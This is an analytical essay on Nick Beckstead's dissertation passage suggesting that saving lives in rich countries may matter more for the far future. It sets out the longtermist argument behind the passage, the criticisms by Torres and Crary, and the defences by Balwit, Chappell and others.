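# Nick Beckstead's passage on saving lives in rich and poor countries, and the dispute over it

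## What Beckstead wrote and the argument it belongs to

In his 2013 doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. His reason was that saving the life in the rich country may have larger indirect effects on other people and later generations. The passage, a few lines on page 11, became widely known from 2021, when Émile P. Torres, a critic of longtermism, presented it as evidence that longtermism could support white supremacy.

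Longtermism is the view that one of the main moral priorities of our time is to influence the long-term future for the better. Its supporters argue that future people have moral worth, that there could be very many of them, and that present actions can make their lives better or worse. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to Torres, gives this argument. Some philosophers discuss a stronger version, which Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, state roughly as the thesis that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. They cite the opening pages of Beckstead's dissertation for this thesis.

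Beckstead also worked inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. According to Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 interview with him, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he had been director of research at Giving What We Can, whose members give mainly to charities in lower-income countries, and a summer analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell. At the time, he sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just become a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

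### The rough future-shaping argument

The lines about rich and poor countries illustrate a much larger thesis. From a global perspective, Beckstead argues, what matters most is doing what is best for the general path along which humanity's descendants will develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He means this "in expectation": each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. He calls his reasoning the "rough future-shaping argument", and it runs in five steps:

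1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would alter that long path, in expectation, by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the future is that valuable and humanity can alter its path to that degree, then doing what is best for the path matters most.
5. So doing what is best for the path matters most.

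Step 1 is a factual claim, and Beckstead supports it with deliberately low guesses. He gives humanity's descendants at least a 1% chance of surviving for another billion years and, if they do, at least a 1% chance of settling other star systems and lasting for 100 trillion years. Multiplying these figures (0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion) gives at least 10 billion expected years of civilisation. He concedes that the exact numbers are arbitrary, but argues that anyone who assigned a much lower chance would be claiming to know more about the future than anybody does.

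Step 2 turns years into value, and here the argument needs ethics. Beckstead divides history into long periods, such as centuries, scores each by how well things go in it, and adds up the scores. That procedure rests on four assumptions:

- **Additionality:** a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
- **Period Independence:** by and large, what a good period adds to history as a whole does not depend on how other periods go.
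- **Temporal Impartiality:** the date of a period makes no difference to its value.
- **Risk Neutrality:** an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

If future centuries go at least as well on average as the last one, 10 billion expected years are worth at least 100 million times as much as the past hundred years. Philosophers dispute some of these assumptions. On a strict person-affecting view, for instance, creating a happy person does not in itself make the world better, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed. Beckstead spends two chapters answering objections of this kind.

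The bar in step 3 is low because Beckstead counts making the future one millionth better as enough. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years, and he thinks people have already done things on that scale by tracking large asteroids and scaling back nuclear arsenals. Step 4 rests on comparing this gain with improvements to the present. If a worldwide effort made this century go twice as well as it otherwise would, it would add one century's worth of value, while the one-in-a-million cut in risk would add a hundred centuries' worth. Beckstead specifies that this comparison leaves out the indirect effects of helping people now, which are the subject of his remark on page 11.

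### Three kinds of benefit

Beckstead introduces the indirect effects with the example of curing a child's blindness. The obvious benefit is that the child has a better life. The parents also gain free time, the school spends less on the child's education, and the child grows up to be a more productive worker, which benefits other people. All of these people affect others, and so on. Beckstead calls these consequences ripple effects, and he thinks one can argue that they outweigh the benefit to the child if they continue for long enough.

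He finds the same idea in a common practice among economists, who count a gain today as worth more than an equal gain later because today's gain can grow in the meantime. At 2% a year, for example, a gain doubles about every 35 years. On that model, most of the benefit of curing the child goes to people not yet born.

He then sorts the good an act can do into three kinds. Proximate benefits are the fairly short-run, fairly predictable ones, such as the child's sight. Speeding up development means that the world reaches the same later stages of wealth, technology and culture sooner. The cured child's work might speed this up by a very small margin if it helps the country's economy grow. A trajectory change is a lasting difference in how the future unfolds. Beckstead suggests picturing the future as a set of graphs that show wealth, happiness or the state of science over time. Faster development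 moves the world along the existing curves more quickly, while a trajectory change gives it different curves.

Thomas Edison's light bulb is his example of the former, since somebody else would have invented it a little later. The United States Constitution is an example of the latter, because its framers could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote still shapes policy and is hard to amend. Preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, would be an extreme trajectory change. Curing one child would change the trajectory only if it had a similarly lasting effect, for example on institutions, values or the risk of extinction.

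The distinction matters for page 11 because Beckstead gives the three kinds different weight. He writes that humanity could realistically bring its progress forward by decades at best, which is little compared with 10,000 expected years. Faster development could still matter a great deal if it made extinction more or less likely, and he explores this possibility with a speculative calculation on pages 71 and 72.

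### The passage on page 11

The remark comes in section 1.2.1, where Beckstead explains why his question matters in practice. People mostly judge good works by their proximate benefits. If the future-shaping argument succeeds, this could mislead them, and how badly depends on which ways of shaping the far future work best. Some are targeted, such as stopping an asteroid, while others are broad, such as improving education for talented young people, and rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Beckstead does not decide between them. He makes the remark while discussing what would follow *if* the broad ways were best, in which case it would be important to learn which causes have the largest ripple effects of the right kind.

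He says that this line of thought can lead to "surprising moral conclusions", and he gives two. One concerns factory farms. Reducing suffering there would be extremely important by ordinary standards that count animals' interests, but Beckstead believes it has very little effect on the far future, so he now ranks it much lower, relative to other causes, than he used to. The other concerns rich and poor countries. In both cases, a humane person would rank the cause highly, but he lowers its relative standing because he expects its ripple effects to be small.

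The passage is four sentences long, not counting a one-word question ("Why?"). In the first sentence, Beckstead suggests that the ripple effects may be "significantly smaller" when someone saves lives in poor countries than when someone saves and improves them in rich ones. Only the rich-country side of the comparison includes "improving" lives. This looks like loose drafting, because the later sentences compare like with like.

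He supports this by saying that richer countries have substantially more innovation and that their workers are much more productive economically. He offers no figures and cites no study.

In the third sentence, Beckstead describes the view he is departing from, which is that saving and improving lives is about equally important in rich and poor countries, provided the lives improve by roughly comparable amounts. He says this holds by ordinary standards, or at least by "ordinary enlightened humanitarian standards".

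Beckstead then draws the conclusion that made the passage notorious. The claim is that, other things being equal, it is substantially more important to save someone's life in a rich country than in a poor one, and he writes that this "now seems more plausible to me". He may mean that he finds the claim more plausible than he used to, which could still leave him doubting it, or that he finds it more plausible than the equal ranking he has just described. Neither reading makes it a flat assertion, but on both he is saying that he has moved towards the claim.

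Beckstead's grounds support this conclusion only with further premises. More innovation and higher productivity seem to be reasons to expect faster development, but the Edison example shows how a real contribution can make something happen sooner without changing the distant future. For the conclusion to follow, the extra effects must last or lead to something that lasts, and they must be good on balance, since a larger effect on the world could equally be a larger harm. Beckstead states neither premise in the passage. He also moves without comment from a country's average worker to what one more survivor would add. Even if all of this is granted, the future-shaping argument is still needed to get from "larger effects on later generations" to "substantially more important".

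Beckstead returns to the example on page 72, in chapter 3, when he sums up how much ripple effects matter. Commentators who treat the passage as a single isolated paragraph overlook this. A defender writing in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* counts three sentences in a thesis of 198 pages and adds that the rest of it does not deal with obligations to people in rich or poor countries. On page 72, Beckstead says that the ripple effects of saving lives in poor countries "may be substantially smaller", and that people would not normally give much weight to this difference in deciding whom to save. This version is weaker because he repeats only the claim about effects and leaves out the conclusion that one rescue is more important than the other. But it does show that he considered the comparison a fair illustration of what his argument could imply.

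### The limits Beckstead set

Early in the dissertation, Beckstead explains that he uses "important", "better" and "matters" to refer only to good and bad consequences for the world in general. In section 1.1.3 he sets aside questions of justice, of special obligations and of how much the present generation should have to sacrifice for later ones, calling them good questions to which he has no quick answers. "More important" on page 11 therefore means "with better consequences overall", and a reader who accepts the sentence could still believe that justice requires helping the poor first. Beckstead does not repeat the definition there, eight or nine pages after giving it, and a reader who sees only those lines will naturally take the word in its everyday sense.

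Beckstead describes his support for the thesis behind the passage as highly speculative and says that he does not have "great confidence" in it. He claims only that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence. He is even more cautious about ripple effects. Just before the two surprising conclusions, he writes that no one knows how extensively, or how positively, ordinary actions affect the far future, and he calls this a major gap in knowledge. If he is right about that gap, the evidence supports the "may" of his opening sentence much better than the "substantially more important" of his last.

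He also separates theory from advice. A financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every transaction. Similarly, he suggests, trying to maximise predictable benefits to people alive today may often be better advice than trying to maximise benefits to future generations, even if the second aim has the sounder theoretical basis. But he thinks the two aims sometimes favour different actions. His examples are hospice care and anaesthetics for animals, which have predictable short-run benefits but arguably much smaller ripple effects than improving people's computers.

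### Later statements

Beckstead used an altered version of the comparison within months. *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's report on an online talk of 15 August 2013, quotes him comparing two acts that each make someone 10% happier. He said that the consequences for technology, politics and the environment may on average be much larger if the act takes place in a rich country than in a poor one, "whether you think they are positive or negative". This version is no longer about saving lives, and it does not assume that the larger effects are good. Dropping that assumption makes the comparison easier to defend, but it also supports much less, because nothing follows about which act is better.

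Beckstead did not bring up rich and poor countries in his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, but Muehlhauser raised a related example. He imagined that curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands more first-rate thinkers two generations later, so that ordinary aid to a poorer country would have enormous ripple effects. He offered this only as an illustration and did not think it likely. Beckstead replied with a list of research that might settle such questions. He also said he wished his dissertation had covered more fully how altruists should act differently if its thesis is true, and he added that uncertainty between moral views might make the practical implications smaller.

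Beckstead returned to the general thesis in later work. The interview *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), published by the effective altruism careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents his distinction between targeted and general ways of improving the future. In 2019 he restated the main argument in a book chapter, "A Brief Argument for the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future". According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, the argument tends to favour reducing the risk of premature extinction and bringing about other beneficial trajectory changes. Beckstead appears to have made no public comment on the page 11 claim since Torres took it up.

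## The critics' case: the passage favours the rich and ignores past injustice

The public criticism of page 11 begins with Torres, a philosopher and intellectual historian who was a longtermist for about a decade before turning against the movement. Torres first used the passage in a 2021 mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, not to Beckstead's ripple effects. Torres's main target was Bostrom's version of longtermism, which they warned could lead to disaster if powerful politicians or lone actors took its central claims seriously. They used Beckstead's lines as an example of where such claims lead.

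Torres's July 2021 essay for Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, brought the passage to a wider readership. Most of the essay concerns climate change, which Torres thinks longtermists play down because humanity would probably survive it. Torres cites Beckstead to reinforce this point.

### The argument

Torres thinks the passage follows from longtermism. Someone who thinks the far future matters overwhelmingly must rank ways of saving lives today mainly by their effect on that future. If innovation and productive work extend a person's influence into the future, saving lives in countries with more of both will rank higher. In Current Affairs' 2023 interview *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres told the magazine's editor, Nathan J. Robinson, that Beckstead had drawn "the correct conclusion from the premises of longtermism".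 If Torres is right, a longtermist has to accept the passage or say which premise is false.

However, the premises of longtermism do not yield the conclusion by themselves. The conclusion also depends on factual assumptions that Beckstead left unstated, namely that the extra effects last and do more good than harm. Torres gives a reason to doubt these assumptions in the same interview, arguing that we are clueless about the world a thousand or a million years from now, and that this favours work on problems we do understand, such as poverty. If we are that clueless, nobody can know that a rescue in a rich country does more for the far future. Torres's charge therefore fits best those longtermists who, as Torres says of Bostrom, regard economic growth as integral to humanity's long-term prospects.

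Torres raises the objection about history immediately after the quotation in the 2021 essay, writing that many countries in the Global South are relatively poor precisely because of Western colonialism, exploitation and political meddling. They mostly leave the reader to work out why this matters morally. Suppose one country plundered another for a century and spent the proceeds on universities and factories. Its workers now invent and produce more, partly because of the plunder. Anyone who ranks rescues by productivity will favour the plunderers' grandchildren over the grandchildren of the people they robbed, and the reason for doing so will look stronger the more was stolen. Acting on the ranking would also help preserve the productivity gap, because the extra help would go to the country already ahead.

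This is the most serious part of the critics' case. Torres cites no economic history to support the word "precisely", but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that past exploitation explains some of the gap. The argument does not refute Beckstead's prediction, because if saving someone in a rich country does more for later generations, that is true however the country became rich. Torres is making a claim about justice, which Beckstead had set aside. The claim is that a benefit gained through exploitation should not count in favour of those who received it, or at least not until the wrong is corrected.

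Torres also argues that the idea has powerful supporters. In the 2021 essay, they point out that Beckstead had overseen tens of millions of dollars in funding for the Future of Humanity Institute, that Toby Ord, a philosopher there and a founder of effective altruism, had called the dissertation "one of the best texts on existential risk", and that numerous effective altruist websites cite it. But Torres names no grant made because of page 11, and in 2023 they acknowledged that a number of longtermists give money to relieve global poverty. A defender who joined an online discussion of the mini-book reported finding nothing in the longtermist literature that developed Beckstead's argument. The harm is therefore one that Torres fears would follow if people with power came to believe that present suffering matters only so far as relieving it improves the far future.

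### Torres's reading and the text

Torres introduces the quotation by saying Beckstead claims that "we should actually care more about people in rich countries". This is a poor paraphrase, because Beckstead compares the importance of saving lives, by which he means the overall consequences, and does not say whom anyone should care about. "Care more" suggests that people in rich countries have a greater claim on our concern for their own sake. Torres has since denied accusing Beckstead of thinking such people intrinsically more valuable, but a reader could easily take the sentence that way. Torres's 2023 wording, that one should "prioritize saving the lives" of people in rich countries, is closer, but it still turns a tentative comparison into an instruction and drops the condition that other things are equal.

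Avital Balwit, the defender who noted that the passage is three sentences in a 198-page thesis, calls Torres's use of it a particularly egregious case of selective quotation. This is wrong about the *Current Affairs* essay, where Torres paraphrases the passage and then quotes it in full a few lines later, including "other things being equal", so readers can compare the two.

Torres does not mention the limits Beckstead set in the framework around the passage, above all his exclusion of justice. Torres then immediately accuses Beckstead of disregarding historical injustice, so a reader would conclude that Beckstead had never thought about the subject. Torres could fairly answer that the exclusion hardly helps Beckstead, because readers need to be told that justice might change the verdict when they compare lives in rich and poor countries, and Beckstead does not remind them there.

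Balwit also objects to the use of Ord's praise, since Ord might have been praising any of the other 197 pages. Torres replied that if they called a book the best ever written, and its author had in passing endorsed a vile conspiracy theory, people might reasonably have questions for them. They added that Beckstead's case is worse, because his claim follows from the argument of the whole work. The analogy justifies asking Ord about the passage, but it doesn't show what he thinks of it.

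Torres's quotation from the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves does not support their claim that longtermists other than Beckstead have "explicitly endorsed this view". In the quoted passage, from an interview that Pummer (2020) published as *Hilary Greaves talks longtermism*, Greaves says that for someone trying to do the most good there is "a clear place" for moving resources from the affluent West to the global poor. She then adds that longtermist thought suggests "something else may be better still".

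Greaves does not say that the something else is saving lives in rich countries. CEPPA, the University of St Andrews ethics centre that hosted the conversation, lists its topics as poverty, global health, extinction and artificial superintelligence, and which problems most deserve our effort. Given those topics, she more likely means work to prevent human extinction. A person could consistently believe that such work does more good than aid to the poor and that saving a life in Malawi matters exactly as much as saving one in Switzerland. Her remark does support Torres's separate worry that longtermism may draw money away from the poor.

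### The charge of white supremacy

The most inflammatory charge takes up very little of the *Current Affairs* essay. Torres writes that critics might suggest that longtermism "supports what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy", because Beckstead supposedly implies that we should prioritise people in rich countries. Torres names Ansley but does not give her definition of the term.

Ansley, an American legal scholar, defined "white supremacy" in a footnote to a 1989 law review article. She uses the term for a political, economic and cultural system, and not only for the self-conscious racism of hate groups. In this system "whites overwhelmingly control power and material resources", conscious and unconscious ideas of white superiority are widespread, and many kinds of institutions re-enact white dominance every day. She writes that a few years earlier she would probably have called this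 "institutionalized racism", but people had since begun to use "racism" for any disfavouring of a white person, however brief or isolated. She adds that she does not mean to inflate her rhetoric, and that some forms of white supremacy are far worse than others.

Most people understand "white supremacy" differently. Commenting on the dispute in 2021, a co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave the ordinary meaning as the belief that white people are superior and should dominate others, combined with a willingness to use violence to achieve this. The broader sense also has a long history. According to an article in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, Martin Luther King Jr., Malcolm X and James Baldwin all wrote of white supremacy in their critiques of American society. The article also describes how legal scholars developed critical race theory, the academic tradition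 to which the co-director traced Torres's usage.

On Ansley's definition, the charge requires that wealth and power in the world divide largely along racial lines, and that favouring lives in rich countries would help to keep them divided that way. It does not require anybody to hold racist beliefs. Ansley was writing about the United States, although she wondered in passing whether her description fitted the whole planet. Because she defines a system, the label cannot properly apply to a paragraph or its author. A paragraph can at most support such a system, which is what Torres says in *Current Affairs*.

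AlexHT, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked Torres beneath the announcement of the mini-book, among other things, what would follow if the poor people were white and the rich people were not. Another participant made a similar point, that in the twelfth century Beckstead's reasoning might have favoured saving a life in what is now Turkey over one in war-ravaged Britain. Both examples show that his criterion is wealth and innovation, regardless of race. But Ansley's definition concerns how power is actually distributed, so hypothetical and historical examples do not defeat the charge.

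AlexHT's question about health services is harder to answer. Governments in rich countries spend heavily on keeping their own residents alive, with money that could save poorer people elsewhere. If helping the rich instead of the poor is enough to support white supremacy, then nearly all public spending in those countries supports it, and the charge is no longer specific to longtermism. Torres's best answer might be that a health service acts on a duty to its own public, whereas Beckstead gives impartial benefactors, who have no such duty, a reason to favour people in rich countries.

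Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, answered the mini-book in March 2021 with *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. He takes Torres to claim that longtermists must give to the rich rather than to the extreme poor, and that this reinforces "racial subordination". Belfield replies that longtermism does not require anyone to give money to today's rich. He says longtermists may fund scientists or organisations in wealthy countries to benefit future generations, much as a donor might pay a laboratory to develop a malaria vaccine. He adds that most longtermists started out trying to end extreme poverty or factory farming and feel torn about the choice.

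Belfield then argues that future people are our moral equals but have no vote or voice, and that present people impose burdens on them without their consent. He thinks this relationship shares many features with racism and colonialism, so he finds it ironic to accuse people of white supremacy when they argue on behalf of the voiceless.

His reply answers the claim that longtermism as such requires gifts to the rich, but it does much less to answer Beckstead's passage, which he does not discuss. The vaccine donor pays people in a rich country to help people elsewhere, whereas in Beckstead's comparison the person in the rich country is the one saved. The powerlessness of future people also does not settle which people alive now should lose out for their sake. Torres objects that the people who lose out would be those who have already been treated worst in the past.

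Some longtermist readers conceded more to the critics. One, who thought the dissertation excellent, wrote in the discussion of Belfield's post that the label, in its scholarly sense, could apply to Beckstead's claim, though not to Beckstead himself. This reader also denied that longtermism in general entails the claim.

The co-director objected mainly to the effect of the word. In a comment below Belfield's reply, he acknowledged that Torres defines the term in the mini-book, but said that Torres usually had not defined it elsewhere and had then faulted people for not knowing the specialised sense. He considered the accusation extremely serious even in that sense, and thought nobody should make it without very strong evidence. He wrote that he found it so upsetting, as someone from a culture shaped by the harms of colonialism, that he could not continue the discussion. He agreed with the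 critics that a community drawn mostly from elite circles in rich countries should not shape the long-term future alone, but thought Torres's language made it harder to bring in the outsiders who could correct that.

### Alice Crary's version

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that there is a "racist strain" in longtermist thinking. Her argument starts with climate change, which she says longtermists treat as less urgent because they think it will not end humanity. She argues that its damage falls mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups, whom long histories of injustice have left exposed to it. She cites Beckstead's comparison as one way an individual longtermist has made this strain worse.

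Crary explains why the history is missing, which Torres's essay does not. She argues that effective altruists and longtermists try to measure well-being from a detached standpoint that belongs to nobody in particular. In her view, they cannot recognise an injustice such as colonial exploitation from that standpoint, because doing so requires knowing who did what to whom and how institutions keep the effects going. If she is right, adding a sentence about colonialism on page 11 would not have repaired the argument. Some effective altruists reply that they can in principle use historical and qualitative evidence, and can evaluate movements for social justice. Crary rejects this reply because she thinks their commitment to the detached standpoint undercuts it.

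Crary paraphrases Beckstead inaccurately. She reports him as arguing that the *inhabitants* of rich countries are generally more "innovative", but he wrote that richer countries have more innovation, which could be due to their laboratories, schools and capital. Her version makes innovation sound like a personal quality of the people who live there, which brings the claim closer to racism than his words do.

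She also records Beckstead's public response, a note he added to page 11 of an online copy of the dissertation. In it he denies that "lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable" and says it is generally best for public health to put worse-off countries first. Crary objects that he has not disavowed the reasoning that led him to the original claim. She is right about that, because a person can accept both statements and still believe that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country has better consequences than saving one in a poor country.

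## The defenders' case: lives of equal worth can differ in their effects on others

Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute when she answered Torres, relies on the same distinction as Beckstead's later note. In her view, the two lives on page 11 have equal intrinsic value, the value a life has in itself, but may differ in instrumental value, the value a life has through its effects on others. This is because someone in a wealthy country might be better placed to prevent a catastrophe or to invent something that improves many later lives. Balwit adds that the claim holds only other things being equal, and that in reality donations do more good in poor countries. She also points out that Beckstead was giving money to fight global poverty while he wrote the thesis. Torres reprinted about half of her post in *A Harmful Idea* and answered it paragraph by paragraph.

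### Balwit's points and Torres's answers

The two sides agree on intrinsic value, since Torres says they never accused Beckstead of ranking the people themselves. Torres objects to letting benefits to future people determine whose lives take priority. Balwit describes the passage as a search for ways to save the lives of future people, and Torres answers that nobody can save the life of someone who does not exist. Torres illustrates this with a runaway trolley. One person is on the side track. Nobody is on the main track, but if the trolley stays on it, a complicated chain of causes will prevent five possible people from being born. Torres thinks Beckstead would divert the trolley and kill the one person, and gives this as a fundamental reason for rejecting longtermism.

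The example counts against treating the creation of a happy person as being as great a benefit as saving a life. The passage on page 11 doesn't depend on that assumption, because a new vaccine, for example, also protects people who would have existed anyway. Someone who gives no weight to creating people could therefore still accept that some rescues do more for other people. But the difference would be smaller, because most of the value in Beckstead's argument about shaping the future lies in distant centuries that will have people in them only if humanity survives.

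Torres's answer about "other things being equal" is more forceful. Balwit says the phrase helps explain why the passage has no clear practical consequences, and that longtermists do not in practice favour saving the rich over the poor. Torres finds it unsettling that starving people should get help only because of present circumstances. They argue that a theory implying that we should kill babies would be seriously wrong even if circumstances always gave us some other reason not to. They say the same of a theory that implies that we should "in theory" care more about people in rich countries.

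This is a reasonable way to test a theory, so pointing to the low cost of aid does not defend the passage if it is wrong in principle. However, a theory that recommends killing babies is about what to do, while Beckstead's sentence compares the consequences of two rescues. Someone can accept that comparison and still hold that it is wrong to choose between people on that basis. The analogy therefore works only against a theory on which the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Balwit cannot dismiss the possibility that Beckstead holds such a theory, because she describes him as a "utilitarian-leaning philosopher". A strict utilitarian who could carry out either rescue at the same cost, with the same benefit to the person saved, would have to choose the one with the better effects on others.

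Balwit finally points to Beckstead's own conduct. He joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, and founded its first US group. He donated thousands of dollars while living on about $20,000 a year as a graduate student. Julia Wise, who corresponded with him around that time, recalled in the discussion of *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* that he gave away 10% of his stipend. She thought the passage depended heavily on the qualifier "other things being equal", since he knew how much further money goes in poor countries.

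Torres approves of the donations but replies that the criticism is of an idea, not of what particular people do. Someone could accept arguments that lead to racist conclusions without ever behaving in a racist way, and the arguments would still deserve criticism. Torres is right that generosity cannot make an argument sound. But the donations are some evidence of how Beckstead understood his own sentence, because anyone who took it as advice about where to give would have given elsewhere.

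### The argument from equal worth

A more general defence came in reply to *Valuing lives instrumentally leads to uncomfortable conclusions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author accepts that saving lives is much cheaper in India than in the United States, but is disturbed by the idea that, if the costs were equal, saving the American should come first. The post gives two arguments for this conclusion. The first is that if we judge outcomes by their total welfare, and people in poor countries have harder lives, then saving someone in a rich country adds more welfare, even without considering later generations. The second is Beckstead's argument, which the author finds "even less palatable".

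Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, replied that some lives undeniably do more for others. If all lives also have equal intrinsic value, it follows that some are more valuable to save, all things considered. One can write the argument as a sum:

value of saving a person = intrinsic value + instrumental value

If two people have the same intrinsic value but different instrumental value, their total value differs. Their totals could be equal only if the less useful person had more intrinsic value, by exactly enough to make up the difference. So anyone who rejects Beckstead's conclusion to defend the equal worth of human beings ends up denying that equality. Chappell thinks the conclusion sounds bad only because people hear it as a claim about inherent worth. He recommends adding the words "for purely instrumental reasons", which he thinks makes it "perfectly innocuous".

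Chappell's logic is hard to fault if the two kinds of value can be added together, but it does not show which lives are more valuable to save. One commenter doubted that anybody could predict this. Another reversed Beckstead's ranking, arguing that rich people use more of the world's resources, so saving a poor person might be better for everyone else. Chappell's argument would be just as valid if that were true.

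The premise of equal intrinsic value also needs some care. As Chappell argued in *Against “Saving Lives”* (2015), equal concern for people means giving equal weight to equal interests, and not everyone has an equal interest in a life-saving treatment. A child who could live another 70 years has more at stake than a person of 90. This brings back the post's first argument, because if people in rich countries can expect longer or happier lives, a utilitarian has a reason to save them first that does not depend on their usefulness to others. Balwit therefore moves too quickly from Beckstead's utilitarian leanings to the equal value of the two lives. Beckstead avoids the difficulty by specifying that the lives improve by roughly comparable amounts.

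The post's author asked whether we are really content to judge that other people's lives are less worth living than our own. That is a fair challenge to the welfare argument, but Beckstead's argument does not depend on how good anyone's life is for the person living it. The author also worried that ranking lives by income is connected to a long and continuing history of devaluing people far away, and this worry does apply to Beckstead.

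### Usefulness and the right to be rescued

The best answer to Chappell is to grant his ranking but deny that it may decide whom we rescue. A commenter on the Forum suggested something like this, arguing that even if some people will predictably do more for others, morality should ignore at least part of that difference. Chappell agreed that how lives rank and what to do about the ranking are separate questions. Philosophers have argued over the second in medicine, where doctors sometimes have too little of a drug for everyone who needs it.

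Chappell's *The Mere Means Objection* (2023), a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, discusses such a case. A rescuer has enough medicine to save either one adult or two children. Two children and a pharmacist are about to die, and three more children are severely ill. If the rescuer treats the pharmacist, she can make more medicine in time to save the three ill children, but the other two will die. If the rescuer treats those two, the pharmacist and the three ill children will die. Treating the pharmacist saves four people instead of two, and Chappell thinks it is the right choice.

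The philosopher Frances Kamm rejects the principle behind that choice. She argues that favouring the person who can produce an extra benefit means deciding against someone else "on the grounds that he is not a means". On her view, the two children lose the medicine because they are of no use to the other patients, which is unfair and denies them equal status as ends in themselves.

Chappell replies that the pharmacist gets no extra weight for her own sake, and that Kamm herself gives too little weight to the three children the pharmacist could save. He then replaces the pharmacist with a machine that can copy the medicine. If the rescuer puts the medicine in the machine, the three ill children live and the other two die. Chappell sees nothing disrespectful in saving the larger number, and he asks how it could be worse to save the pharmacist in addition to those three.

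This is a good reply when the rescuer knows what the pharmacist will do and the people she helps would otherwise die of the same disease. Beckstead's passage on page 11 is further from ordinary medicine. The bioethicist Dan Brock separated the question of whether a health service should count indirect benefits, which go to people other than the patient, from whether it should count benefits other than health, such as economic output. The pharmacist's benefits are indirect, but they are saved lives. Innovation and productivity are much broader benefits, and one could agree with Chappell about the pharmacist and still think a hospital should ignore innovation and productivity.

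In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Giving priority to good people* (2012), the effective altruist Will Crouch imagined two strangers drowning, one a factory line worker and the other a medical researcher about to make a breakthrough that will save tens of thousands of lives. Crouch, who later changed his name to William MacAskill and became a leading advocate of longtermism, argued that a rescuer should save the researcher. He also argued that health services should spend more on people whose jobs do more good, that similar reasoning favours the young over the retired, and that talented and hardworking children should, other things being equal, get more educational resources.

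Several readers objected that this would reward people who were already privileged. Crouch accepted that the factory worker's disadvantage is a reason to help them, but thought the many lives at stake outweighed it. The researcher would get priority for the sake of the people she would later save, including some of the world's poorest. Other readers complained that Crouch was judging individuals by statistics about their group, and one compared this to the surveillance of people in groups with high crime rates. Crouch replied to worries about uncertainty by arguing that good evidence is enough. He gave the example of someone who walks into a crowd with a bomb strapped to them, whom we may restrain without being certain that they will do harm.

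But a bomb is evidence about that particular person. A job is weaker evidence of what someone will do for others, and the average productivity of a country is weaker still. The complaint about statistics therefore applies more strongly to page 11 than to Crouch's researcher, whether or not Beckstead is right about the averages.

Utilitarians can also oppose Crouch's policy for utilitarian reasons. Chappell does not want emergency doctors to judge their patients' social value, because such judgements are unreliable and distorted by biases about privilege and status. Making such judgements official could also stigmatise people and undermine social solidarity, and he expects these harms to outweigh the small gains. Chappell makes this argument in a textbook that MacAskill co-edits. On the Forum, he added that acting on differences in instrumental value might reinforce historical and existing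 inequalities. If that harm exceeded the good done, utilitarians too should ignore people's usefulness when deciding whom to save.

That brings Chappell close to Torres's point about colonialism, although he argues from consequences. His rule would no longer hold where ignoring usefulness did more harm than good, as in the pharmacist case. Kamm's objection would still apply there, so her position fits better with Torres's demand that a theory be right in principle.

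On page 11, Beckstead does not directly contradict either position. Kamm is concerned with whom we may favour and Chappell's rule with how doctors should decide, whereas Beckstead compares consequences and sets justice aside. He does contradict the belief, which he attributes to ordinary humanitarian standards, that the two rescues are about equally good for the world. His ranking would conflict with Kamm's position if somebody used it to choose whom to save. He gives some encouragement to do this, because he offers the example while explaining why his question matters in practice. It is less clear how far rules for hospitals should bind a charitable foundation, which does not face two patients in need of one dose and has to compare causes somehow.

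### What "other things being equal" excuses

Some effective altruists had no objection to abstract reasoning but thought Beckstead had written the passage badly. Garrison, a Forum user who commented below Belfield's reply to Torres, called the passage "so divorced from the reality" of what saving a life costs in different countries. Garrison later said a short parenthesis noting that saving lives is typically far cheaper in poor countries would have removed the objection. Garrison also wanted strong norms against arguments for moving resources from the world's worst-off people to its best-off, because powerful people have used such ideas to justify inequality. Garrison's example was a 1991 memo in which Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, argued that moving pollution to poorer places was economically efficient.

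Another participant, who had put Torres's mini-book on a course syllabus and admired the dissertation, wanted more than a note on cost. This reader thought Beckstead should at least have said that his premises were extremely speculative, and could have warned that the reasoning might lead people to neglect global poverty. The reader also suggested being very wary of any argument that concludes "we should prioritise people like ourselves".

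Holly Elmore replied to Garrison that if anyone may think hypothetically, it is a philosophy student writing a dissertation. Another commenter defended "decoupling", which means considering a claim apart from its context and associations, and thought a philosophy dissertation was an almost ideal place for it. AlexHT took "other things being equal" to mean that Beckstead was offering one reason why saving lives in rich countries matters more, not concluding that it matters more overall. The Cambridge co-director defended the passage as abstract philosophy but conceded that one could reasonably call it "thoughtless" coming from a white Western author in this century.

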